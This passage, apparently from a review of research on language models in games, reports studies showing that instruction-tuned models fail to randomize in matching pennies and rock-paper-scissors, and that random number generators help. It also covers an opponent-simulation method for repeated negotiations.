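In matching pennies, a model has to draw an action, not just state that each has a 50% probability. Language models choose each word at random from a probability distribution, but Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that models trained to follow instructions give almost the same answer every time, even when they can describe the right distribution accurately in a single reply. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-trained version was worse at sampling from a distribution than its base model.

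An opponent can exploit predictable play. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities and played the move that beats the most likely one. Every instruction-trained model was more predictable in some rounds than the base models were in any round.

*Do Language Models Mix?*, by the economist Joshua Foster (2026), is the most detailed test of recent models. Foster used three commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which is its maker's most capable, and three models with public weights. In his version of matching pennies, each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's prize and then the column player's.

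| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because this makes the column player indifferent. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. With k = 8, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering, close to the 96% of human subjects who did so in an earlier experiment. A column player who knows this can earn at least 1.95 by always playing Right, instead of the equilibrium 1.5, which reduces the model's prize from 1.875 to about 1.

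Many of the models could calculate the equilibrium. In a sample of their written reasoning, all 48 replies from Gemma 4, from Qwen3.8 and from Haiku as the column player calculated the right mixture and then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same behavior in a similar game. With k = 2, where both actions are equally good in equilibrium, the models chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 96% of replies. Foster reversed the order in half the prompts, so the pooled choices were split almost evenly and looked like fair coin tosses.

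Foster also tested whether the models could carry out a mixture they did not have to choose, by telling them which probabilities to use, with no opponent or prizes. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely action. Luna chose the less likely action in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 expected if it had followed the instruction.

When models could see their past choices, the share of each action came closer to the target, but the order of the choices did not come closer to random. Five of the six models, told to mix two actions equally over ten decisions, switched actions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while fair coin tosses would produce about 12 such sequences. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would beat a player who switched at least 80% of the time in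 at least 80% of rounds after the first.

Giving the models a random number generator solved most of this problem. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the prescribed and actual frequencies. Even exact randomization would leave a gap of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others by chance. For models with access to the generator, the last column shows how much more than its equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn in the game if it knew the model's past frequencies.

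| Model | Gap without generator | Gap with generator | Opponent's extra payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | no clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | no clear gain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 4% to 14% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 4% to 14% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 4% to 14% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 4% to 14% |

Models could remain exploitable in the game because they chose whether to use the generator. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions with k = 2, but in only 7% with k = 4 or 8, when Top looked more attractive. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also distinguishes choosing to randomize from being able to. Weaker models played deterministically regardless of the prompt, while stronger ones randomized more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

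A prompt can sometimes replace the random number generator. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and derive its choice from it. The paper reports that this protected a model in 100-game rock-paper-scissors matches against a strong opponent. Foster's games last one round, and he leaves open whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit the models.

### Simulating the opponent

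Other researchers try to make language models better belief-based players. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, study repeated negotiations between a buyer and a seller who each keep their limits secret. They prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent. For instance, an opponent may agree to a good deal only after one particular message, which a fixed strategy is unlikely to send. They also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times with the full history in their prompts. The models' results in the last five rounds were mostly no better than in the first five.

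Liu and colleagues' method follows smooth fictitious play. A second language model reads the past negotiations and imitates the opponent. The first model drafts several possible messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation against the imitator for each one, and sends the message with the best simulated result. When the imitator is unsure how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to favor the first model, which encourages that model to try new approaches. They report significant improvement over repeated negotiations.

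The paper proves a regret bound of order √T for the version of smooth fictitious play that inspired the method, in games with few actions. The bound requires exact frequencies and deliberately added noise. The language version has neither, because it estimates the opponent's behavior from text and sends the message with the highest simulated payoff. The simulation covers the opponent's replies within one negotiation but assumes the opponent behaves the same way from one negotiation to the next, so an opponent who understood the method could still try to steer it.
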